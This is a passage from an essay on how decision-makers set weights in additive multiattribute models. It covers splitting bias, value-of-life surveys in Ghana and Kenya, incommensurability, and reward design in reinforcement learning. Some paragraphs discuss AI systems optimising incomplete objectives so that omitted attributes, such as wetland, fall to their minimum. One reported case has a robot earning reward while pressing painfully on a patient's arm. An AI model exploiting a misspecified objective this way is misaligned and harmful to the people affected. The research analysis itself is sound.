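The way an analyst divides up the attributes can also change the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives, split into three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives that appeared in more detail. This happened with several weighting methods, though somewhat less with those that derived weights from judgements of whole options. Listing an objective in detail may therefore give it too much weight, while any attribute left off the list gets none.

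Jacobi and Hobbs, in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007), model this as a failure to move far enough from an equal split. Suppose an official whose considered weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 starts from equal weights and moves only halfway towards them. With three attributes, the official gives wetland a weight of 0.27, which prices a hectare at about $3.4m. Now suppose the analyst divides wetland into bird habitat, fish nurseries and public access. Equal weights would give these three attributes a total of 0.6, and moving halfway from there to the considered weight of 0.2 leaves them with 0.4. If all three rise and fall with the area of wetland, a hectare is now priced at about $6.4m. An AI that prepared the list of attributes could therefore push the weights up or down even if humans set every one.

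It is less clear how often individuals do this. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) shows that averages over a large group can suggest a bias that doesn't describe its members. In a later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, splitting an attribute sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it. The paper's explanation is that people's numbers mainly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how strongly they prefer one to another. If so, an official who writes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 may mean little more than "lives, then money, then wetland". An analyst who calculates a price of $33m from those numbers would then be assuming precision that the official didn't supply.

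### Lives against cash in Ghana and Kenya

GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities, needs to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that raise incomes. In 2019 it worked with the research organisation IDinsight to ask people like those the programmes serve how they value the two outcomes. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 1,820 people in poor households in Ghana and Kenya. Interviewers used two methods with the same respondents.

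With the first method, respondents said how much they would pay for a product that lowered their own risk of dying over the next ten years by 5 in 1,000. They could pay in instalments, since few had much cash. The average answer was $393, adjusted for local prices. Dividing this by the reduction in risk gives about $78,600 per death averted, more than double what the researchers' preferred extrapolation from rich countries predicts.

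The order of the questions affected the answers. Respondents who heard first about a reduction of 5 in 1,000 offered $452 for it, while those who heard first about 10 in 1,000 offered $668, only about one and a half times as much for twice the benefit. Each respondent then priced the other reduction. The published averages imply that the first group offered about $847 for the larger reduction and the second group about $337 for the smaller one, so both kept roughly to a ratio of two to one. People were fairly consistent with their own first answer, but the amount they offered for a given reduction seems to have depended partly on which one they heard about first, although chance may account for some of the gap between the groups.

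In the second method, respondents acted as a decision-maker choosing between programmes for their community. One programme would save slightly more young children, and the other would give cash to more households. Redfern and colleagues varied the number of households to look for the point at which people switched from one to the other. They estimated that saving one child was worth as much as giving $1,000 each to about 91 households, with a wide margin of error. But 37.8% of respondents never switched to the cash programme, even when it would have reached 10,000 households. In Ghana, 52.1% never switched.

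People can refuse to switch for several reasons. Interviews showed that some doubted the cash would be handed out properly or spent well. That is a doubt about facts, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would weigh a child's life against money that really arrived. Others may have ranked saving lives above any amount of cash. That is a definite ranking, but it sets no upper limit on the amount, and the survey's statistical model could estimate a limit only if people switched.

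The two methods also gave different results for age. What people would pay implied that saving a child under five was worth about 1.1 times as much as saving an adult under 40, while their choices for the community implied about nine times as much. Both could be accurate, since a parent with little money is answering a different question from someone who allocates a public budget. Redfern and colleagues think the strong preference for the young is probably real, because respondents gave clear moral reasons for it. But the same analysis produced a negative value for saving people over 40, which the researchers advise against taking literally. None of the people interviewed argued against saving older people.

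GiveWell has written that it does not believe the survey results represent a true, credible set of preferences. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* reports that it still relies on them in part and describes new pilots to improve on them. Its staff also assign weights, but these can vary from year to year as people join and leave. An organisation in this position has to allocate money before better weights are available, so it uses the ones it has.

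### When there may be no single rate

Some people who refuse a trade may be objecting to the comparison itself. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. His test is whether a slight improvement to one option makes it the better one. If careers in law and music were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice, but many people would still not think it better. Raz also argues that certain relationships partly consist in refusing some comparisons. In his view, someone willing to name a price for giving up a friend doesn't understand friendship.

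An official could apply the same test to the flood plans. Suppose neither plan seems better, and then Plan B becomes $10m cheaper. If the two had been exactly equal, B should now be better. An official who still can't say which is better has no exact trade-off rate between lives, money and wetland. The additive model can't represent that state of mind, because under any fixed set of weights, improving one of two tied plans makes it the better one.

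In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang agrees that two options can be unequal without either being better, but denies that this makes them incomparable. Her example compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one small improvement could turn a pair we can compare into a pair we can't, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. She calls their relation parity. A critic can reply that many small steps often add up to a difference in kind, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Chang's view is still the more encouraging of the two for officials setting weights, because it lets those who can't name an exact rate keep comparing plans and reject the clearly worse ones.

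An economist might answer that the government has to choose anyway, and that its choice reveals a rate. If it picks B, it treats 40 lives and 500 hectares as worth at least the extra $2bn. With a hectare at $2.7m, that implies at least about $17m per life. More choices would narrow the figure. Raz and Chang can accept this arithmetic. Someone who becomes a lawyer hasn't shown that law was the better career or that choosing music would have been wrong.

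The reply does give governments a practical reason to settle on a rate. If officials decide each case afresh, they may spend $30m to prevent a death on one coast and refuse to spend $12m to prevent one on another, when the same money could have saved more people. A common rate would avoid this, even if it were only a convention because there was no true rate to discover.

They could also give a range for the rate instead of a single number, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for representing incomplete preferences. An official might say only that a death averted is worth between $10m and $33m. With a hectare still at $2.7m, Plan A scores higher if a death averted is worth less than about $17m, and Plan B scores higher if it is worth more. Since the official's range includes both possibilities, the formula wouldn't settle the choice, and the official would have to make it some other way.

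## How much harm do wrong weights do?

Errors in the weights often do no harm, because very different weights can lead to the same choice. For example, an official may pick the right flood plan whether she values an averted death at $10m, $33m or anything in between. How often this happens depends largely on the options, especially on whether plans that do well on one attribute also do well on the others.

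### When rough weights work

Dawes reported five comparisons between human judgement and simple weighting formulas. In one, clinicians used 11 personality-test scores to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. In two others, different groups of judges predicted the first-year grades of the same 90 graduate students from 10 facts about each. The fourth compared predictions of the ratings that a university's faculty later gave to 111 students. In the fifth, people estimated the "value" of ellipses that differed in size, shape and greyness. The experimenters had calculated the true values with their own formula. The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with the true answers.

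| Task | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

The random-weight result is an average over 10,000 sets of weights, each random except for having the right signs. The fitted weights come from a regression on some of the cases and were tested on the rest. Even random weights did at least as well as the judges. Equal weights beat fitted ones on grades and faculty ratings, but not on diagnoses. Sample size partly explains this. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they outperform equal ones. The diagnoses were predicted from test scores, with about 78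 patients per score, but there were only nine students per predictor for grades. Sample size explains the faculty ratings less well, because equal weights still did better there with 37 students per predictor.

The other reason is that the predictors overlapped. Students with high test scores tend to have good grades too, so a formula that stresses test scores ranks students in much the same order as one that stresses grades. Einhorn and Hogarth derived a lower limit for this kind of agreement in 1975. In *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, McClelland (1978) gives the limit for two attributes that vary equally. If the attributes are not negatively correlated, scores under equal weights correlate at 0.71 or more with scores under any other positive weights.

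All these tasks had an outcome to predict, which value judgements lack. An official who gives wetland too little weight has set the wrong goal rather than made a poor forecast. Dawes did recommend equal weights for some cases in which nobody can measure the outcome, such as admitting the students who will have the most fulfilling careers, but a prediction of fulfilment can still be right or wrong. For value weights, we can only ask how closely scores under the wrong weights agree with scores under the right ones.

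### Options that force a trade-off

Suppose an official cares about two attributes, and an analyst rescales them so that both vary equally across the options. The official's true weights are w and 1 − w, but the analyst uses equal weights. If r is the correlation between the two attributes, McClelland shows that the two sets of scores correlate at

√[ 0.5(1 + r) / (1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − r)) ]

With true weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this becomes

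√[ 0.5(1 + r) / (0.68 + 0.32r) ]

The result is about 0.94 when r is 0.5, 0.86 when r is 0, and 0.49 when r is −0.8. In the last case, an equally weighted sum accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in what the official wants. When the attributes conflict, a plan's strength on one nearly cancels its weakness on the other, so the sum depends very little on the attribute the official cares about most.

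When a decision is hard enough to need a formula, the attributes tend to be negatively correlated. In McClelland's example of university admissions, test scores and grades rise together among applicants in general, but the committee needs help only with applicants who are high on one and low on the other, since those who are strong or weak on both are easy to judge. More generally, removing every dominated option leaves the frontier, where any gain on one attribute means a loss on another. McClelland estimates that the correlation between two attributes on a typical frontier is between about −0.7 and −1. In the Denver case, the correlation between stopping effectiveness and avoiding injury was −0.98.

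A capable AI would make such conflicts more common. Among flood plans drawn up by people, a good engineer's plan may be safer, cheaper and less damaging to the wetland than a bad engineer's, and so would rank higher under almost any weights. An AI that can search through thousands of designs will find the improvements that require no trade-off. It will then offer officials only plans in which saving more lives means spending more money or losing more wetland. The final choice therefore depends more on the weights as the AI gets better at finding plans.

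### What a wrong choice costs

The correlation can overstate the damage, because the government needs one good plan, not a correct ranking of all of them. McClelland therefore also calculated how much of the best attainable score people keep when they choose with the wrong weights. On a frontier shaped like a quarter circle (x₁² + x₂² = 1), with true weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the best option has values of 0.95 and 0.32 and scores 0.79. Choosing with equal weights gives an option with 0.71 on both attributes, which scores 0.71, or 90% of the maximum, even though the two sets of scores correlate at only about 0.35 along this frontier. Swapping the two weights loses 40% of the maximum.

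Losses can be larger when the frontier is close to a straight line, because an additive formula then picks an option at one end. Suppose that each $1bn spent on the coast, up to $4bn, averts another 50 deaths, and that nothing else matters. An official who would pay at most $10m to avert a death should spend nothing, because averting 50 deaths is worth only $500m to them. But if the official's weights imply $33m per death, the formula spends the full $4bn to avert 200 deaths, which the official values at only $2bn.

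Getting the weights in the right order prevents most of the harm. On the quarter circle, if the true weight is 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 still gives at least 95% of the maximum value. McClelland also describes Newman's study of 24 cars that the Automobile Club of Southern California had rated on 11 attributes. The car that ranked first under equal weights scored 59 points under the club's own weights, compared with 68 for the best car. The best car did rank first when the weights were based only on the attributes' order of importance.

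This is encouraging, since people can rank attributes more easily than they can weigh them. But the official who meant $10m and wrote 0.5 for deaths and 0.3 for cost got the order wrong, because the matching weights are 0.23 and 0.46. People tend to adjust too little for the length of a scale, and this can put the weights in the wrong order, which is the more harmful kind of error. With only Plans A and B to choose from, the official loses about 5% of the best score. The loss might be far larger with an AI that could design any plan on the frontier.

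Slovic and colleagues point out that errors about what people want are hard to detect because many decisions are insensitive to them. An agency could choose sensibly among a few human-made plans for years, using weights that would lead it to choose badly once an AI offered it the full range of efficient plans.

### Attributes with a weight of zero

An omitted attribute has a weight of zero, and people often omit them. In three studies, and again at a high-tech firm, Bond and colleagues found that people left out nearly half of the objectives they later called relevant. They rated the missing objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, add that people leave out objectives even when a decision has significant consequences for their own lives.

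If the officials forget the wetland and scale their other two weights up to 0.625 and 0.375, Plan B loses 0.59 to 0.66 instead of winning. That may be a tolerable mistake while A and B are the only plans. But an AI that designs new plans to score well on deaths and cost will drain the wetland whenever that saves any money.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources and several attributes, each of which people want more of. They give an AI an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the AI keeps improving its score on that objective. The paper proves that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the AI could still raise its score by shifting resources from it to an attribute in the objective.

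This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible level might be tolerable. The main theorem assumes that for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states at least as good as u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, optimising any incomplete objective does unlimited damage if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, in that people end up below any given standard, however low. Given some technical assumptions, the compactness condition holds if each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it uses, as there is more of it.

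Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1. The total rises at first, then levels off and falls. The designers end up worse off than when they started, whichever two attributes they choose.

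The flood table doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Its values are linear, and no plan can lose more than 1,000 hectares of wetland, so forgetting wetland can reduce the total value by at most 0.2, its weight. But the analyst based the 1,000-hectare limit on the plans they had in mind, and an AI designing its own plans might propose one that destroys 5,000 hectares.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The AI could hold everything outside its objective constant, so that any gain on the objective would be a real gain. That is difficult when the list of things to hold constant is long and partly unknown. Or people could keep revising the objective. This guarantees improvement for a time if the AI wastes no resources, if it changes the world slowly relative to how fast people react, and if the objective always contains the attributes that matter most at that moment. Bond and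 colleagues found that people leave out nearly half of their own relevant objectives, so the last condition is hard to meet.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information people would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable AI. Their lower bound is roughly the information needed to identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of acceptable outcomes the AI needs to know about. It needs to know about many because most will turn out to be unattainable. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest terabytes for each outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. They also prove that an AI with a suitable objective, even one containing little information, can improve on the starting point if people limit how hard it optimises.

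The bound assumes that the value of one outcome can't be inferred from the value of any other, or, in a second version, from the value of any outcome outside its group. Human values have more structure than that, since someone who minds losing 100 hectares also minds losing 101. The additive model assumes the opposite, that three weights and three value functions determine the score of every possible plan. The danger therefore depends on how well a short list of attributes captures what people care about, including in outcomes that nobody has yet considered.

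The difficulty remains if an AI learns people's objective from examples instead of being told it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a learned objective can fit its data closely and still produce bad results once a system optimises it. This happens mainly because optimisation leads to situations unlike those in the data.

### Reward weights set by hand

Engineers have long set weights for optimisers by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and an engineer decides what earns reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in the field, mostly graduate students, choose the rewards for a very simple task. A simulated creature lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't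 thirsty, and the aim is to maximise the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

Participants chose four rewards: one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, but 53% submitted rewards that failed to express the task in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant chose −1, 0.3, −0.35 and 1. Because rewards add up over time, the best strategy under these numbers is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the numbers look sensible as ratings of the four conditions. Most participants (83%) rated how good each condition was in itself, and Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the errors.

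People who tried several sets of weights didn't reliably keep the best one. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried more than one set and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had rejected a set that, with at least one standard learning algorithm, did clearly better than their final one.

The participants made much the same mistake as an official who writes 0.5 without noticing the $33m. Their numbers were a reasonable way to express importance but were wrong for the formula that used them. The comparison is imperfect because engineers also choose rewards to help a program learn quickly, and value weights don't have to do that.

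Later studies tested ways to help people design rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) used the same kind of grid and had 11 practitioners choose between ready-made reward functions, with and without a measure of how well each one matched an expert's preferences. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues had 11 practitioners set eight weights themselves for a simulated lunar lander. All of them could see the scores their weights gave to 15 pairs of landings that an expert had already compared. Six also saw a single number for their overall agreement with the expert. Landers trained on those six people's weights reached the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny, and people made many adjustments, averaging 44 with the number and 50 without it.

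Wrong weights do less harm in some tasks. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), which covers simulated arm movements, found that the weight on distance from the target could vary by three orders of magnitude with hardly any effect when the reward didn't penalize effort. When it did, too large a weight on effort made the simulated user fail the task. This fits McClelland's argument, since saving effort conflicts with reaching the target.

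*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that language models now typically write reward functions that far outperform human-written ones on benchmarks. Most of these functions are still weighted sums. In one simulation, a robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's separate measure of human preferences gave the robot a poor score. People watching a video might have missed the problem, because video doesn't show force. When two of the paper's authors rated videos of assistive tasks like this one, their judgements of success correlated with the benchmark at only 0.36, compared with 0.78 for simpler tasks such as pressing a button.

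### Which verdicts survive

In sensitivity analysis, analysts vary the weights to see whether the verdict changes. In McClelland's version, they first discard the dominated options and choose sets of weights that together cover the range people might plausibly hold. They then find the best option under each set and calculate how much of the best score someone would lose by using the wrong weights.

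McClelland applied this to the Denver bullets, using only stopping effectiveness and severity of injury. Of the 80 bullets that experts had rated, an additive formula could pick only three, whatever the weights. With a weight below 0.33 on stopping effectiveness, it picks the least harmful bullet, which is also the least effective of the three. Between 0.33 and 0.54 it picks a compromise, and above 0.54 it picks the most effective and most harmful bullet. Someone whose true weight on stopping effectiveness was 0.7 would get only 65% of the best score by using equal weights.

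Denver's actual formula in effect counted harm twice, so stopping effectiveness had a weight of about a third. That is almost exactly the weight at which this simplified version switches from the first bullet to the second.

Of the two flood plans, Plan B scores higher whenever the weight on cost is less than 0.5 minus 0.3 times the weight on deaths averted. Suppose the officials disagree about the weights, but all of them would put the weight on deaths averted between 0.4 and 0.6 and the weight on cost between 0.2 and 0.3. Plan B scores higher under every such combination, so they can approve it without agreeing on exact weights.

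However, the weights that match $10m a death lie outside those ranges and favour A. The ranges must allow for mistakes in stating weights as well as disagreements about them. Officials may spot an implausible price more easily than an implausible weight. If the ranges are too wide to settle the choice, more questions can narrow them. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) asks people to compare invented examples, chosen so that the answers rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

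When an AI offers thousands of plans along a smooth frontier, almost any change in the weights changes the winner, so it is more useful to look for a plan that does well under all plausible weights. On the quarter circle, the option that scores 0.71 on both attributes gets at least 93% of the best possible score for any true weight between 0.3 and 0.7.

Varying the weights can't reveal a missing attribute. But once someone has thought of a possible omission, the analyst can calculate how much weight it would need to erase a plan's lead. Plan B leads Plan A by 0.05. If B would move 300 families out of their village and A would move none, a new attribute for displacement, scaled from 300 families (worst) to none (best), would need a weight of only about 0.05 to erase B's lead.

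## Does weighing get harder as outcomes gain dimensions?

The flood table has three attributes, and the families who would lose their village would make a fourth. A real plan might need thirty, from insurance premiums to fish stocks. Officials who cope with three attributes might do much worse with thirty, either when they compare whole plans or when they set the weights. The difference matters because a computer can compare the plans once it has the weights.

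### How hard is a comparison?

Most people can see at a glance that a plan which saves more lives for less money is better. It is much harder to choose when each plan has large advantages over the other. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, a paper they revised in October 2026, turn this observation into a measure. Suppose someone compares options x and y, which have levels x_k and y_k on attribute k, and each unit of that attribute is worth β_k. An option's value is U(x) = Σ β_k x_k, which is the additive model with straight-line value functions. The comparison gets easier as this ratio rises:

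|U(x) − U(y)| / Σ |β_k(x_k − y_k)|

The ratio is |P − C| / (P + C), where P is the total of one option's advantages over the other and C is the total of its disadvantages. The numerator is the overall difference in value, and the denominator adds up the sizes of the differences on every attribute, whichever option they favour. The ratio equals 1 when one option dominates the other, because every difference then favours the same option, and 0 when the advantages and disadvantages cancel exactly.

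In the model, people get only a noisy impression of which option has the higher value, and the impression is more precise when the ratio is higher. If τ is its precision, they choose the better option with probability Φ(√τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the precision is zero, this probability is one half.

Shubatt and Yang give an example with three attributes that count equally. The option (10, 7, 9) beats (3, 15, 5) by 26 to 23. It is 7 ahead on the first attribute, 8 behind on the second and 4 ahead on the third, so the ratio of its lead to the total size of the differences is 3/19, or about 0.16. If the first option is replaced with (3, 14, 9), which also adds up to 26, the options tie on the first attribute and differ by 1 and 4 on the others, so the ratio rises to 3/5. The lead is still 3 points, but the advantages to weigh on each side are much smaller.

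With the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Plan B leads Plan A by 0.10 on deaths averted and 0.10 on wetland, and trails by 0.15 on cost. The ratio is 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14. By this measure, choosing between the flood plans is slightly harder than the harder of the two examples, even though the plans have only three attributes.

### Mistakes with the weights in hand

Shubatt and Yang tested the measure on 493 people recruited online, who chose between phone plans for an imaginary customer. The plans had two to four charges, such as a monthly fee, a price per gigabyte and a yearly device charge. Participants knew how much data the customer used and could earn a bonus that grew with the money they saved. Each made 50 choices, ten of which repeated earlier ones.

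In one pair of plans, the first cost $17.58 a month, $2.14 per gigabyte and $179.28 a year for the device. The second cost $16.32, $2.92 and $207.36. The customer used 6 gigabytes a month, so each extra dollar on the monthly fee added $12 a year and each extra dollar per gigabyte added $72. The first plan was $69.12 a year cheaper, and the ratio was 0.70.

In this experiment, the customer's usage fixed the weight of every charge, so participants only had to do arithmetic, not decide what they valued. They still made mistakes, and made more when the ratio was low. Shubatt and Yang's linear fit gives an error rate of about 6% when one plan dominates and about 28% at a ratio of 0.14. The pattern stayed the same when they controlled for the size of the saving, so participants weren't just failing to tell apart plans that cost about the same. It also barely changed when they excluded participants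 who reported using a calculator.

People were also less consistent on hard comparisons. Shubatt and Yang ran a similar experiment on delayed payments and analysed existing data on gambles. Across all three kinds of choice, people were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict an earlier answer on the hardest comparisons than on the easiest.

The participants only partly noticed the difficulty. Based on the fitted lines, their estimate of the chance that a choice was wrong rose from about 13% under dominance to 25% as the ratio approached zero. The actual error rate rose from about 6% to 32%, so people were too cautious about the easy pairs and too confident about the hard ones. An official choosing between two flood plans might likewise feel fairly comfortable with the choice despite having a good chance of getting it wrong.

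The phone-plan study tests Dawes's claim that people combine information badly more cleanly than his own examples did, because its participants had the right weights and still made mistakes, whereas his doctors and admissions judges might have been using the wrong weights. Officials would have weeks to decide and a spreadsheet to do the arithmetic, but they would still need weights to put in it. The phone-plan weights could be based on a customer's data usage, and there is no comparable source of weights for lives and wetland.

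### More attributes or more conflict?

The ratio doesn't depend directly on the number of attributes. Thirty attributes that all favour Plan B make for an easy choice. If an analyst splits wetland into bird habitat and fish nurseries, and B's lead of 0.10 is shared between them, the ratio stays at 0.14. If B is instead 0.15 ahead on birds and 0.05 behind on fish, its net lead on wetland is still 0.10, but the ratio falls to 0.05/0.45, or 0.11, because the single wetland figure had offset B's deficit on fish against its lead on birds.

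A longer list will usually contain more conflicts of this kind. If all the differences between two plans are the same size, and each is equally likely to favour either plan, the average ratio is 0.38 with four attributes, 0.20 with sixteen and 0.08 with a hundred. The ratio falls more slowly if the attributes tend to improve together. On a frontier, it can be low even with few attributes.

Shubatt and Yang's data offer a partial test of whether the number of differences between options matters in itself. In 99 cases, two versions of a choice have the same ratio, but one version merges two of a plan's advantages, or two of its disadvantages, into a single charge. In the example above, merging means raising the first plan's device charge to match its rival's and lowering its data price to compensate. The plans then differ on two charges instead of three, with the same yearly saving. On average,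 people were no more accurate with the merged version, as the model predicts.

But that average combined two opposite tendencies. People chose the better plan somewhat less often when the merger combined its advantages, and somewhat more often when it combined its disadvantages. They seem to have paid some attention to how many charges each plan was better on, as well as by how much. The evidence for this is only suggestive, and only one of the 99 cases clearly contradicted Shubatt and Yang's model on its own. But a rival model, in which people discount large gaps on a single attribute, explained about as much of the variation in choices (34%) as theirs did (36%), and the two together explained 42%.

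Someone who counts attributes would say Plan B beats Plan A two to one. If the analyst split cost into construction and maintenance, and A were cheaper on both, the count would be tied at two. Weber and colleagues found that splitting an attribute can raise the weight people give it. The phone-plan results suggest that splitting might also influence people's choices when they already know the weights.

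People can make a comparison easier by ignoring part of it, which economists who run choice surveys call attribute non-attendance. Some participants in the kidney experiments may have done this, since those with the steadiest answers relied on few features but reported using more. The ratio suggests why this is tempting. An official who overlooks the wetland only has to compare 0.10 on deaths with 0.15 on cost, which makes the choice easier by raising the ratio from 0.14 to 0.20. But the official then picks Plan A, which ranks lower under their own weights. A quick and steady answer is therefore weak evidence that someone has considered everything on the list.

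A low ratio does not mean that little is at stake. At the prices these weights imply, Plan B's lead is worth about $670m. A national programme ten times as large on every attribute would have the same ratio of 0.14, but the wrong choice would cost $6.7bn. Choosing between plans that differ greatly in opposite directions can be as confusing as choosing between plans that are similar in every respect, but a wrong choice can matter far more.

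The phone plans had at most four charges, so any estimate of how well people would weigh thirty attributes is an extrapolation. The model gives a reason to expect people to do worse with thirty, but it leaves out memory, which a list that long would also strain.

### Answers that drift towards the middle

Officials could avoid comparing whole plans by putting a price on one attribute at a time. A common method is to show someone a list of amounts of money and ask whether they would prefer each amount or the thing being valued. Their price is the amount at which their answer switches. In Shubatt and Yang's model, people who find the thing hard to compare with money switch too close to the middle of the list. If they can't compare the two at all, their average switching point is the exact middle.

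Shubatt and Yang tested this prediction on gambles and delayed payments, but not on goods with several attributes. In the gambling experiment, which had 151 participants, most choices favoured bets like a 94% chance of $4.75 over bets like a 19% chance of $23.50. When participants valued the bets instead, which bets they rated higher depended on the unit they answered in. Those who priced the bets in dollars gave the long shots higher prices on average, much as the Las Vegas gamblers had. Others stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each bet, and they rated the safer bets higher.

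The same pull towards the middle of a list could distort a price per death averted. Suppose an official who would pay $10m is shown a list from $0 to $100m. The pull would raise the answer. The analyst could instead ask how many deaths a $1bn scheme would have to avert to be worth funding, with a list from 0 to 1,000. The official's considered answer is 100, and the pull would raise that too. But an answer of 200 would imply a price of only $5m, so the pull would make the official's price look too high on the first question and too low on the second.

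Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, found a related pattern across a much wider range of decisions. In 30 experiments, people chose how much to save, work or give away, forecast prices, played strategic games and judged policies. Each experiment varied one relevant quantity, such as the interest rate or the wage. After each decision, participants stated how certain they were that it was the best one they could make. In 28 experiments, they responded less to the quantity when they were less certain. As their stated chance of being wrong rose from zero to 50%, their responsiveness fell by a third on average. Raising incentives tenfold in five of the experiments made no meaningful difference.

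One of these experiments resembles the choice between flood plans. Participants rated their support, from 0 to 100, for a policy that would raise every household's income by $10,000 but also increase inflation by between 0 and 20%. Support fell as inflation rose, but less steeply when people were unsure of their ratings. Unsure participants rated the policy lower than more confident ones did when inflation was low, and higher when it was high. Another experiment asked how much the government should be willing to spend to cure a disease that affected up to 100,000 people. Uncertain participants' answers also depended less on the number of people affected.

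Enke and colleagues couldn't know how much people in the policy experiment cared about inflation, so a weak response there might have reflected their actual priorities. But eight of the experiments had a correct answer, and people responded too weakly in all eight. People also tended to be most certain where there was no trade-off, as when a policy causes no inflation. This fits Shubatt and Yang's finding that comparisons are easiest when one option dominates the other. All of the tasks had very few dimensions, as Enke and colleagues point out, so the results don't show whether responses would weaken further with more dimensions.

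If uncertainty blunts people's weights in a similar way, the weights will end up too close together. The official who would pay $10m to avert a death has weights of 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31, which favour Plan A. Moving each weight a third of the way towards an equal split gives about 0.26, 0.42 and 0.32, and Plan B then wins by only 0.002. The fraction is an illustration, since Enke and colleagues measured how strongly people respond to a change, not how they set weights.

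Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, urge caution about evidence of this sort. They prove that inconsistency, confidence and attenuation don't necessarily track how well someone understands a choice. They define understanding by how much value the person can expect to get from the choice. Someone can become more consistent and more confident and still do worse, because neither measure reflects how much value each mistake loses. An official who wavers over differences of $1m but never over differences of $1bn is choosing well, even if they score badly on a test of consistency. The phone-plan results are less open to this objection, because Shubatt and Yang could observe the mistakes directly and knew how much money each one lost.

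### Adding by machine, comparing by hand

The phone-plan results are a good argument for the additive model. Once someone has set the weights, a computer can apply them to thirty attributes as accurately as to three, without making the participants' mistakes.

Setting the weights separately also keeps each judgement small. With thirty attributes, an official who uses swing weighting gives 29 ratings, one at a time, while an official who compares two whole plans has to weigh as many as thirty differences at once. The first official can also reuse the 29 ratings for every new plan the AI proposes, as long as the plan fits within the same scales. The second has to start again with each plan.

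But each rating is itself a comparison. An official whose weights for deaths and cost are 0.5 and 0.3 has to recognise that averting 200 deaths is worth more than saving $4bn. The ratio for that judgement is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so it is easier than choosing between the two plans but still hard. The official then has to say how much more averting the deaths is worth. Rating the saving at 60% means judging it exactly as valuable as averting 120 deaths. The two sides of that comparison are equal, so the ratio is zero.

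A weight is a trade-off rate, the point at which someone is indifferent between two changes, so to measure any weight precisely, an analyst has to ask about changes that the person values almost equally. The analyst learns little from easy questions, because everyone who cares about both lives and money will prefer a plan that is better on both, whatever their weights. When people set weights separately from judging plans, they no longer have to add up many differences, but they still have to compare two changes that are close in value.

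The analyst can reduce the remaining errors by changing how the questions are asked. In Shubatt and Yang's model, direct choices between two options are noisy but not biased, so the errors should largely cancel over many questions. When people pick prices from a list, a pull towards the middle of the list would not cancel, which is a reason to ask for choices instead. If a choice involves only two attributes and each option is better on one, people also can't decide by counting the attributes each option wins on. But each choice reveals much less than a price does, so thirty attributes would require a great many questions.

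Showing people both ends of a scale before they answer, as swing weighting does, might help too. Enke and colleagues tried something similar in two follow-up experiments, in which participants first considered how they would respond to very small and very large values. The evidence on whether this made them more responsive was mixed.

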